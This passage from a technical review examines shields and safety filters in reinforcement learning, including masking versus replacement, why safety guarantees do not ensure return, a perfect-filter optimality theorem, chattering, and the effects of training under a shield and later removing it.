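At the threshold of 0.2, the random agent stayed within the limit in all four models, but the greedy agent's risk stayed above 0.2 in the power-management task and on the small drone grid because the same δ-shield blocked none of its actions. A random policy is therefore not a worst case, and a tester who tried only the random agent would have approved a shield that fails with an agent trained for reward. This matters less for the classical shield, because its proof also covers the greedy agent and the test only has to find mistakes in the code or the model. Without such a proof, passing the test with one policy is evidence only about that policy.

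Heck and colleagues do not report how much reward the agents earned. The share of allowed actions is no substitute for that figure, because a shield can allow most of an agent's actions and still block the few it needs to finish the task.

### How masking and replacement reshape a policy

As in the earlier example with three actions, a random policy behaves differently under a pre-shield and a post-shield. For any policy π, a pre-shield, or action mask, gives each allowed action a the probability

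π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), summed over the allowed actions b

A post-shield with a fixed fallback action adds all the probability of the blocked actions to the fallback and leaves the probabilities of the other allowed actions unchanged.

Suppose an untrained network gives a blocked action a probability of 0.7 and two allowed actions, A and B, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Masking the blocked action raises A to 0.67 and B to 0.33. Replacing it with B as the fallback leaves A at 0.2 and raises B to 0.8.

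Masking can also magnify small chance differences in probability that come from the initial weights. If the blocked action has a probability of 0.98 and the allowed ones have 0.018 and 0.002, the agent takes the first allowed action 90 per cent of the time after masking. If the policy puts all its probability on blocked actions, the formula divides by zero, so the designer needs another rule. In that case, the shields of Heck and colleagues choose uniformly among the safest actions.

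### Why an untrained network differs from a uniform choice

An untrained network may behave quite differently from a uniformly random policy. Its behavior depends largely on how the agent turns the network's outputs into an action. If the agent samples actions using the outputs as probabilities, and the initial outputs are all similar, the policy is close to uniform. If the agent always takes the action with the highest output, the policy is deterministic and may choose the same action in every state.

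On the track, a network that always chooses "right" reaches the goal in 4 steps and never triggers the shield. One that always chooses "left" moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, and the shield intervenes at every second step. Neither network has learned anything and neither causes a violation, but the first has a success rate of 100 per cent and the second has a success rate of 0.

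Another example is a policy that randomly picks left or right once for each of cells 1 to 4 and keeps those choices. There are 16 such policies.

| Untrained policy | Shield | Falls | Reaches the goal | Moves back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coin toss at every step | No | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| New coin toss at every step | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One coin toss per cell, then fixed | No | 50% | 6.25% | 43.75% |
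| One coin toss per cell, then fixed | Yes | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Under the shield, a fixed policy reaches the goal only if it chose "right" in cells 2, 3 and 4, which has probability 1/8. A single wrong choice traps it, whereas a walker that chooses again at random at every step eventually gets past these cells. A real network's choices would not be independent across cells, since it often chooses the same action in similar states, but it can get trapped in the same way.

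If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, every rollout from the same start state is identical, so repeating it adds no information. A tester can learn more by drawing new initial weights for each rollout, varying the start states, and including the uniform policy and one constant policy for each action.

### Policies that keep choosing badly

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested its filter on an undertrained driving policy, which steered a simulated vehicle through four traffic scenarios five times each. Without the filter, the vehicle hit the road boundaries an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per run in the four scenarios. With the filter, it never hit them. The test is meaningful because the high counts without the filter show that the policy needed correcting. However, collision counts don't measure the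 vehicle's progress along the road.

Brorholt measured both violations and performance using a deliberately bad policy, the "Shielded Layabout". This policy always proposes the most unsafe action, so the shield makes all other decisions.

In the first of Brorholt's two tasks, the agent must finish before a deadline, and each move is either slow or fast. Fast moves usually carry a larger penalty. The Layabout always proposes a slow move, and the shield changed about 2.9 of the roughly nine moves per run to fast ones. No shielded agent missed the deadline in the tests.

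Brorholt also used the Layabout to check that the shield had been transferred correctly from one program to another. Because the Layabout is a fixed policy, any difference in its results must come from the programs or from chance. Its average cost was 27.3 ± 0.8 (95 per cent confidence interval) in one program and 28.9 in the other. Brorholt considered these similar enough, but the second figure lies outside the first's interval, so more rollouts would have helped show whether the gap was due to chance.

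In the second task, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing for two minutes by hitting it with a hammer. It decides ten times a second whether to swing, and it should swing as rarely as possible. If the ball becomes too slow, that counts as a violation and the agent receives a new ball. The Layabout never proposes a swing. An unshielded agent learned almost the same behaviour by accident, because the penalty for a violation was set so low.

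| Agent | Average swings per run | Average violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to stand idle, no shield | 0 | 5.06 |
| Layabout with the shield | 69.2 | 0 |
| Trained under the shield for 12,000 runs | 36.9 | 0 |

This shield was not fully proven correct. Brorholt divided the ball's positions and speeds into 520,000 small squares and simulated 256 points from each to estimate where each action could lead. This method can miss some outcomes, so the rollouts were important evidence that the shield worked. The Layabout was a demanding test because it repeatedly lets the ball drift to the edge of the safe region, where a gap in the shield is most likely to matter.

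The Layabout needed almost twice as many swings as the trained agent. The shield made all of the Layabout's swings, intervening in only 5.8 per cent of decisions but often having to hit the ball at a poor moment. The shield could perform the task only because its specification, keeping the ball in motion, already covered most of it.

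## Why the guarantee does not establish performance

A guarantee that holds for every policy covers Brorholt's Layabout and his trained agent equally, so it gives no way to tell them apart.

### A guarantee for every policy includes the worst one

Let J(π, σ) be the expected return of policy π under shield σ. Someone who knows only that a system runs under σ has to allow for every possible policy, and can therefore conclude only that

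min J(π′, σ) ≤ J(π, σ) ≤ max J(π′, σ)

where the minimum and maximum are over all policies π′. The lower limit is the only performance that the guarantee ensures. To raise it, one needs a further fact about the policy, such as a test result.

On the six-cell track, the return can be as low as 0 even when the shield works correctly. Under the shield, the policy that always proposes "left" moves between cells 1 and 2 forever, so it never violates the safety constraint but also never reaches the goal.

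If violations carry a penalty, the guarantee rules out the worst returns, but a safe agent can still perform poorly. In the Avoid task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, an agent has to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. It earns 1,000 for arriving, loses 1,000 if a robot catches it, and loses 1 for every step, with at most 100 steps per episode. Ruling out capture therefore raises the lowest possible return from below −1,000 to −100. One agent, trained without a shield, learned to stay in a corner that the robots could not reach, so a shield could not have made it safer. It earned −100 on average, the lowest return possible without capture, while the best policy would have earned 991.

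The same paper proves that the agent will eventually reach the goal under two extra conditions. The shield must keep it out of dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach the goal, and the policy must be "fair", meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. "Always left" is not fair, because it never tries "right" in cell 2.

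Fairness does not limit how many steps a policy takes to reach the goal. A policy that goes right only one time in a hundred in cells 2, 3 and 4 is fair and reaches the goal with probability 1, but it takes almost two million steps on average. In the paper's Evade task, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, a random policy under the shield had only an 8 per cent chance of reaching the door within an episode.

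The guarantee does establish performance when the only goal is to avoid failure. Suppose an agent that balances a pole earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and a shield prevents it from ever falling. Every policy under this shield earns the highest possible return, so proving safety also proves performance. If the reward also subtracts the energy that the motor uses, the shielded policies no longer all earn the same return. Brorholt's bouncing ball task likewise combines avoiding failure with another objective.

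### Three sources of lost return

A shielded system can fall short of the best possible return because the safety specification rules out the best policy, because the shield is stricter than the specification needs, or because the policy makes poor use of what the shield allows. Three reference values separate these causes:

- J* is the highest expected return of any policy, safe or unsafe.
- J_spec is the highest expected return of any policy that meets the specification.
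- J_σ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve under the shield σ.

The total shortfall is then

J* − J(π, σ) = (J* − J_spec) + (J_spec − J_σ) + (J_σ − J(π, σ))

The terms on the right are the return lost to the specification, the return lost to the shield's strictness and the policy's shortfall. None of them is negative if the shield enforces the specification. If the shield allows some unsafe policies, as the optimistic shield does, J_σ can exceed J_spec because the system can gain return by breaking the specification.

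Suppose the agent on the track gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 8 steps and 0 otherwise. The policy "always go right" is safe, arrives in 4 steps and never triggers the shield, so J*, J_spec and J_σ are all 1. The random walker arrives in time with probability 0.36, and the whole gap of 0.64 is due to its policy.

The shield might also bar cell 4, perhaps because the designer's map wrongly shows a second cliff there. The safety proof would still hold, since an agent in cells 1 to 3 can always avoid both cell 0 and cell 4. But the agent can reach the goal only through cell 4, so J_σ would be 0 and the shield would account for the entire gap of 1.

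| Policy | Cells the shield bars | Success rate | Cost of the specification | Cost of the shield's strictness | Shortfall of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any policy | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training could fix the random walker's low success rate, but it can't get any agent through a barred cell. Someone who saw only a low success rate would not know whether to train the policy longer or correct the map.

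All three losses can occur together. Suppose the car from the earlier example starts at rest, 20 cells from the wall, and must get within two cells of it in as few steps as possible.

| Driver and shield | Steps needed | Extra steps | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest driver, who crashes afterwards | 6 | – | – |
| Fastest driver who can still stop | 7 | 1 | Specification |
| Fastest driver under the shield for a slippery road, on a dry one | 8 | 1 | Shield's strictness |
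| Driver who always proposes speed 1, under the same shield | 18 | 10 | Policy |

The slow driver loses 12 steps in all. A better model of the road would save at most one of them.

### When safety itself costs return

The Refuel task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* shows how a specification can reduce return. A rover has to cross a grid from one corner to the other, past an obstacle on the diagonal. Each move uses energy and has uncertain effects, and the rover receives only noisy information about its position and battery. It earns a reward of 10 for arriving, and the episode ends if it hits the obstacle or runs out of energy.

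The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge before it gets too far from a charging station, so the rover may need several attempts before its moves turn out well enough to reach the goal. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached it. An unshielded rover risked running out of energy and, in many but not all cases, reached the goal in under 13 steps. It broke the specification and earned more reward. This advantage faded as episodes grew longer, because the shielded rover had more chances to reach the goal.

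This comparison is between two trained agents, so some of the difference may come from training or from a shield that is stricter than necessary. But the reason for taking the risk applies beyond this comparison. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that an agent may accept a small risk to avoid a long detour that would reduce its return. If the specification forbids that risk, neither a better shield nor a better policy can recover the lost return. The designer would have to give the rover more time, add charging stations or tolerate some risk.

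### When the shield is stricter than it needs to be

A shield can be too strict because its model is too cautious, as with the slippery road, or because its designer simplified the safe set. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, note that engineers commonly replace the true set of safe actions with a simpler convex set inside it, so that a computer can easily find the nearest safe action. The policy then cannot use any safe action outside the simpler set.

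If the specification tolerates some risk, excess strictness can be unavoidable, as the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues showed.

Excess strictness lowers the best achievable return only if it rules out all the best policies. A shield that blocked "left" in every cell of the track would be much stricter than necessary, yet every policy under it would reach the goal in 4 steps, so the lowest possible return would rise to the maximum. But the designer would have to know the solution already to build this shield, and the policy would have nothing left to decide.

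### A proof that the shield need not cost anything

Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce the return that a learner can eventually reach. Their proof is the strongest reply to the view, held by many researchers, that safety filters normally reduce performance.

They start from what they call a safety-critical MDP. This is an MDP with a discount factor γ below 1 and a set of failure states, in which the agent should maximize its expected return subject to

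Pr(sₜ is not a failure state, for every t) = 1

Let W be the safe region, A_safe(s) the set of actions that the classical shield allows in state s, and φ(s, a) the action that a filter executes when the agent proposes a. Oh and colleagues call the filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state s in W:

φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), for every action a
φ(s, a) = a, for every action a in A_safe(s)

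The upper condition makes the filter safe, and the lower one makes it maximally permissive. The classical post-shield, computed from an exact model, meets both.

The next step is to treat the filter as part of the environment. In the resulting "filtered MDP", the agent may propose any action, and the transitions and rewards are those of the action that the filter executes:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))
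r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

On the track, this produces an environment without a cliff. In cell 1, both "left" and "right" take the agent to cell 2.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in W, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also needs some technical conditions for continuous states and actions. It then makes three claims:

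- Safety: whatever policies a learning algorithm produces during training, the system never leaves W.
- Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
- Optimality: if a policy's expected return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the highest possible there, the same policy run through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy.

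### Why the theorem holds

The safety claim follows from the induction used for the classical shield. For convergence, Oh and colleagues observe that the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so an existing convergence proof applies if its other conditions also hold there. These conditions typically require the algorithm to visit every relevant state and action often enough and to adjust the size of its updates suitably.

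The optimality claim rests on the Bellman equation, which relates the highest return obtainable from a state to the highest returns obtainable from the states that can follow. In the filtered MDP, it is

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For the best safe policy, it is

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

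where s′ is the state that follows a. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and it leaves every safe action unchanged. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) therefore runs through exactly the set A_safe(s). Both maxima are over the same options, so the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, and the best return in the filtered MDP must equal the best return of a safe policy.

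A suboptimal policy has the same return in the filtered MDP as it does when run through the filter in the original environment, because in both cases it earns the reward for the action that the filter executes at each step. The two returns therefore fall short of the optimum by the same amount.

With γ = 0.9, the best safe return on the track is 0.73. A policy that proposes "left" in cell 1 and "right" everywhere else also earns 0.73 under the shield. It is optimal in the filtered MDP, although without the shield it would go over the cliff at its first step. The theorem therefore applies to a policy only when it runs with the filter it trained with. Interventions also need not lower the return, since the shield overrides a quarter of this policy's actions and the policy still earns the best safe return.

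### What the theorem leaves to the policy

The theorem proves that J_spec equals J_σ under a perfect filter, so the shield's strictness causes no loss of return, but the other two losses in the three-part split remain. Because the theorem compares the learner with the best safe policy, its guarantee does not cover any return that the specification rules out, such as what the risk-taking rover earned in short episodes.

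The guarantee also does not improve a poor policy. On the track with γ = 0.9, the random walker earns 0.34 under the shield, 0.39 less than the best safe policy. "Always left" earns nothing and falls short by 0.73. The theorem applies to both policies, but it shows only that each policy's shortfall is the same in the filtered MDP as under the real filter.

An imperfect filter can exclude the best safe policy. The shield that bars cell 4 blocks a safe action in cell 3, so it fails the permissiveness condition. Training under it is safe, but even the best policy in that filtered MDP has a return of 0. If the specification tolerates some risk, the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues means that in some models no ordinary shield can serve as the perfect filter. The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues preserve the best safe return in that setting, but the agent must choose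 its budgets as well as its actions.

The theorem also leaves open how long training takes. Oh and colleagues describe what happens as the learner's shortfall approaches zero but leave the speed of convergence to future work. On the track, an agent that starts with "always left" and never explores receives no reward, so nothing prompts it to change. Convergence proofs exclude this case by requiring enough exploration.

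In a related theorem, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy. They say the result is of limited practical help because learners rarely find an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous.

Markgraf and colleagues also identify "action aliasing" as a way a filter can slow learning. Many filters replace a forbidden command with the nearest safe one, so different forbidden commands can lead to the same executed command. Suppose a filter limits a robot to 2 m/s, but the best speed for its task is 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 5 m/s, the robot drives at 2 m/s. Proposing 4.9 m/s has the same effect and earns the same reward, so an algorithm that improves the policy through small changes gets no signal that the robot should drive more slowly.

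Markgraf and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in one fixed state. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe command after 50 updates. With the filter in the environment, the policy never proposed a safe command, and the corrected command was still not the best safe one. With the filter inside the policy, the policy also failed to reach the best safe command. That command was available throughout, so the learning process caused the shortfall, not the filter's strictness.

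### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their argument on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. Both use a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward the faster it drives around a circle and the closer it stays to the line, and it must not cross the wall.

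One study compared two safety filters for a car, both of which use a fallback policy that a neural network learned in advance. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate of whether the car is safe. The rollout-based filter, a form of model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps and allows the proposed action only if the car comes to a stop without a violation. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so an error in the learned fallback can make this filter too strict but not unsafe.

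Oh and colleagues trained the policies under both filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a filter, ending the episode after each violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. They ran each method with five random seeds and compared the results after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

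| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with the rollout-based filter | None | Level with SAC alone | Highest |
| SAC with the value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Level with SAC alone | About level with SAC alone |
| SAC alone | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Level with the filtered policies | Below the rollout-based filter |
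| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower; level with the others after longer training | Very low; about level with SAC alone after longer training |

The car committed no violations under the rollout-based filter, which agrees with the safety claim. Its returns with either filter were at least as high as without one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rollout-based filter helped on Circle by keeping the car from wasting training time driving into the wall. On Goal, many routes avoid the obstacles anyway, so the filter had less to prevent.

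These results are weaker evidence for the optimality claim. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, and neither filter was known to be maximally permissive. The theorem also compares the learner with the best safe policy, whose return nobody knows for these tasks. If SAC is far from the optimum, a filtered policy that does as well as SAC could be too.

The Circle results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Without a filter, SAC's return levelled off at a lower value than with the rollout-based filter, even though the unfiltered car could in principle have driven exactly the same way and earned as much. SAC had therefore settled on a suboptimal policy, so a flat learning curve does not show that the policy's shortfall has reached zero.

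The comparison also leaves out the work of making the filters. The fallback policy took two million training steps, 20 times as many as the task policy on Goal. A designer who reuses one filter for many tasks can spread this training across them, as Oh and colleagues point out, but for a single task it may exceed the training time saved. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety margins and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. This makes the filter's results look somewhat better than they would have with a margin chosen in advance.

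### Policies that keep pushing against the filter

A policy that did not train with the filter may repeatedly propose the same kind of forbidden action. The controller steers towards a limit, the filter pushes the system back, and the controller steers towards the limit again. Engineers call this motion "chattering", and Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) studied it in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. The "always left" policy also chatters on the track.

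Training in the filtered MDP can remove chattering if it lowers the return, because the learner then receives less reward for it. A finished controller cannot adapt in this way, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the filter instead. A standard predictive filter compares only the next command with the proposed one. Theirs considers the next M commands and minimizes

Σ w(j) · ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1

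π(xⱼ) is the command that the controller would propose j steps ahead in simulation, and uⱼ is the command in the filter's plan. The weights w(j) make later corrections count for less. The safety constraints on the plan stay the same, and so does the guarantee. But the filter must be able to simulate the controller, so it does not suit a machine that a person steers by remote control.

In a test of the filters, a real quadrotor had to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, but the specification allowed only 0.75 metres. No safe policy could have followed this path, so the specification itself caused part of the tracking error. Oscillation near the limits, which depended on the filter, reduced performance further. The table gives averages over five flights.

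| | No filter | Standard filter | Filter with M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation near the limits | – | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Overall rate of change of the commands | 2.59 | 30.26 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction | – | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Steps with a noticeable correction, out of 497 | – | 76 | 194 |

The filter that looked further ahead intervened more than twice as often and produced a much smoother flight, because it made small corrections early instead of large ones at the last moment. A low intervention rate therefore does not indicate good performance. This filter is not perfect by Oh and colleagues' definition, since it may change a command that is still safe. A perfect filter preserves the best return that a policy can reach by learning, but a filter that intervenes earlier can work better with a controller that does not learn.

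Chattering can also put the safety guarantee at risk. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the filter's model and its error bounds may not hold for rapidly changing commands if nobody tested such commands when building the model. The drone may then respond in a way the model does not cover, and the filter's next correction may come too late to prevent a violation.

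## Training under the shield and removing it afterwards

A controller that never trained with its filter can chatter against it. Training with the shield in place avoids this but may produce a policy that works only with the shield, like the one on the six-cell track that proposes "left" in cell 1 and "right" everywhere else. Whether this happens depends largely on what the learner records when the shield blocks an action.

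### What the learner records about a blocked action

Many learning algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Q-learning, one of the simplest, starts with arbitrary values, often 0, and adjusts them after every step. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest value.

With a mask, the agent never takes a blocked action, so the value of that action never changes. On the track, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the value of "right" in cell 1 rises to 0.73 while "left" stays at 0. If the designer removes the mask, the agent still goes right, although it has learned nothing about the cliff.

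The outcome changes if every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 1. The goal is four steps away, so the value of "right" falls to −4. "Left" still has a value of 0, which is now higher, so the agent walks off the cliff as soon as the mask is removed. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) describes the same effect, in which a blocked action can look like a safe alternative because the agent has never received a negative reward for it.

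If the shield replaces actions instead, each intervention involves a proposed action and an executed one. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent update both. The executed action gets the reward that followed it, and the proposed action gets either the same reward or a punishment. The table shows what the agent learns about "left" in cell 1. The value of "right" there is 0.73 with a reward at the goal and −4 with a negative reward at each step.

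| What the learner records for "left" | Value of "left", reward at the goal | Value of "left", cost per step | Choice in cell 1 without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mask) | 0 | 0 | "Right" with a reward at the goal, "left" with a cost per step |
| The result of the executed action | 0.73 | −4 | Either, because the values are equal |
| The same result minus a penalty of 1 | −0.27 | −5 | "Right" |

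Crediting the proposed action makes the shield part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP of Oh and colleagues. In that environment, "left" is as good as "right", so the agent has no reason to avoid "left". Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must therefore stay active after training. It must also stay active if proposals were punished during training, they say, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

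The learning algorithm may limit whether the proposed or the executed action can be stored for training. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn from actions chosen by their current policy. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore say that these algorithms must store the proposed action, together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions that their current policy did not choose. They may instead store the executed action and treat the filter's corrections as expert actions to imitate.

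Storing only the executed action can also harm the policy while the shield is still on. In the version of the track where each step gives a reward of −1, the value of "left" in cell 1 stays at 0 because the shield blocks that action and it is never updated. Q-learning uses the highest value in cell 1 to update the value of moving there, so "left" in cell 2 gets a value of −1, against −3 for "right". The agent then moves back and forth between the two cells forever. To prevent this, the algorithm must ignore blocked actions when it looks up the highest value in a state.

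### Whether to penalize blocked proposals

A penalty tells the learner that a proposal was unsafe without letting the violation happen. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount whenever the shield intervenes. For continuous commands, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

R′ = R − α · ‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²

R is the ordinary reward for the executed command, and the designer chooses the weight α. This form gave the best results in their experiments.

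The penalty also helps with action aliasing. For the robot that a filter limits to 2 m/s, proposals of 5 and 4.9 m/s no longer earn the same reward. With α = 1, their penalties are 9 and 8.41, which pushes the learner toward lower speeds. Once its proposals fall below 2 m/s, the ordinary reward can guide it to the best speed of 1 m/s.

In principle, if the filter is perfect, the penalty does not lower the highest reward a policy can earn. A policy can always propose the action that the filter would have executed, earning the same reward and avoiding the penalty, so an optimal policy never needs correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument but warn that the weight α affects the result in practice, and that the learned policy is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions.

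A penalty can also make a learner too cautious. If the best route runs along the edge of the safe region, an agent that explores by proposing random actions will often be penalized there, and it may settle for a slower route. A penalty without an active filter does not protect the machine during training, because unsafe commands still reach it.

The "informed" shield of Könighofer and colleagues gives the agent a negative reward for every blocked action in each state the agent enters, including actions it did not propose. The agent can thus learn about several unsafe actions without taking any of them.

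### When convergence results still hold

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the shield and the original MDP into a single product MDP. Existing convergence results apply to it for the same reason they apply to the filtered MDP, but only under two conditions that are easy to violate.

The learner needs to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The water tank's shield, for example, records how recently the valve changed. If the learner observed only the water level, "close" would sometimes close the valve and sometimes not, and its observations wouldn't explain why. The learner doesn't need this extra information if the environment's current state alone determines which actions the shield allows, as it does on the track.

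The shield must also respond to a given proposal in the same way throughout training. Its response may be random, but the probabilities must stay fixed. A fallback rule such as "execute the allowed action that the agent currently rates highest" breaks this condition if the learner records only its top choice, because the ratings change as the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. The ranking then counts as the agent's action, and the shield always treats the same ranking the same way.

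A shield that a program recomputes or gradually switches off during training also fails the condition until it stops changing. A fixed penalty meets the condition but changes the reward function, so the algorithm converges on the best policy for the penalized reward. In every case, as in the filtered MDP, the result applies to the policy only together with its shield.

### What shielded training did for the learner

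Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learning in four kinds of simulation: robots in grid worlds, a car driving round a block, the water tank, and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four. In the water tank, both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded agents reached it much sooner. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

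One experiment compared the choices described above in a grid world where a robot had to visit two regions in order while another agent circled the middle. The robot found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions instead of proposing one and received no penalty for blocked actions. Ranking also sped up learning, because the robot could update up to four actions after one step.

Later work supports the finding that shields often speed up learning, and suggests why. In the Obstacle task of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, an agent must get through a maze of traps. A random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, and reached the exit after about 47 with one. An agent in its first episodes behaves much like a random policy, so the shielded learner received a positive reward from the start, while the unshielded learner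 learned mostly from episodes that ended in traps.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers for a small quadrotor with a predictive filter in place and tested them in simulation and on a real drone. They drew the start state of each episode at random and redrew it if the filter could find no safe plan from there. They report that their changes removed violations during training, made learning faster and reduced chattering. A PPO controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was added, whereas one trained with the filter and a penalty of α = 1 flew more smoothly.

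Pranger and Könighofer compared training with and without a shield in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile agents. In one of them, an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava, where it slips sideways with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. The researchers trained agents with a shield that blocked actions whose risk exceeded 0.01, with a stricter shield that used a threshold of 0.001, and with no shield, and averaged five training runs for each.

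The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. Under this reward function, an agent can earn a high average reward without being safe. One that reaches the goal in nine episodes out of ten and falls into the lava in the tenth still averages 0.8.

In the other grid world, an adversary patrolled the agent's route. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, so the problem was visible in its return, while the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The comparison does not fully isolate the shield's effect, because the shielded agents used a version of PPO that accepts masks and the unshielded ones used ordinary PPO.

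### Adding a shield to a finished policy

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much performance a designer can lose by adding the shield only after training. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a ball that falls and bounces. The five tasks included a voltage converter and an industrial oil pump. In the paper, a "pre-shield" is active during training and a "post-shield" is added afterwards. The terms refer to training, not to the order of events within a step.

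In the cruise-control task, a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing, and the penalty grows with the distance between them. Brorholt and colleagues trained one agent under the shield and another without it, then added the shield to the second after training. Several actions were often safe when the shield intervened, so they also tried to improve the finished policy by changing which one the shield picked.

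| Policy and fallback rule | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Shield added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shield added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added later, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Trained under the shield | 6,912 | – |

When the fallback was a random safe action, the agent shielded only after training had a cost 65 per cent higher than the one trained under the shield. The best fallback rule recovered only 5 per cent, and the rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that contradicts it. If the agent has learned to follow the other car at an unsafe distance, the shield keeps forcing it out of the situations its strategy aims for,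 and no choice among the safe actions makes that strategy work.

Agents trained under the shield outperformed the others across the five tasks. When the penalty for violations was small, the unshielded agents had the lowest cost, but only because they violated the specification. Larger penalties reduced the violations but did not rule them out.

The size of the benefit depends on the task and the learner. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each player steers a snake towards apples and tries not to collide. With a simple learner and the shield active in the test games, the agent trained under the shield won 96 games out of 100, compared with 54 for the agent trained without it. With a neural network and a different map, adding the shield before training rather than after made almost no difference, as long as the shield stayed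 on.

### What happens when the shield is removed

A designer may have good reasons to remove a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* mentions that a shield can be too strict for a task in which violations are unfortunate but not critical, and that a policy is easier to analyse formally without one.

Könighofer and colleagues tested removing the shield from the neural-network agent after training. They rewarded the agent for cutting off the other snake, which meant taking risks. In training, the shield blocked moves whose risk of a collision in the near future exceeded a limit λ. They trained four versions for 270,000 steps each, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

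| Training | Average reward with the shield | Wins with the shield | Average reward without it | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 95.97 | 913 | 78.13 | 870 |
| Shield that only blocks, λ = 0.01 | 93.26 | 906 | 39.06 | 698 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 97.50 | 919 | 60.28 | 776 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 96.89 | 925 | 45.05 | 741 |

With the shield on, the four versions were nearly equal. Chance could easily shift a result of about 910 wins in 1,000 games by 18 in either direction, so their order means little. Removing the shield cost the version trained under a shield that only blocks 208 wins, compared with only 43 for the version trained without a shield.

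Penalties reduced the dependence on the shield but did not remove it. Playing without a shield, the policy trained under the strict informed shield won 78 more games than the policy trained under the blocking shield, but 94 fewer than the policy trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the timing of the penalties is the cause. The shield penalizes moves that could lead to a collision later, and an agent may find these penalties harder to learn from than the collision itself.

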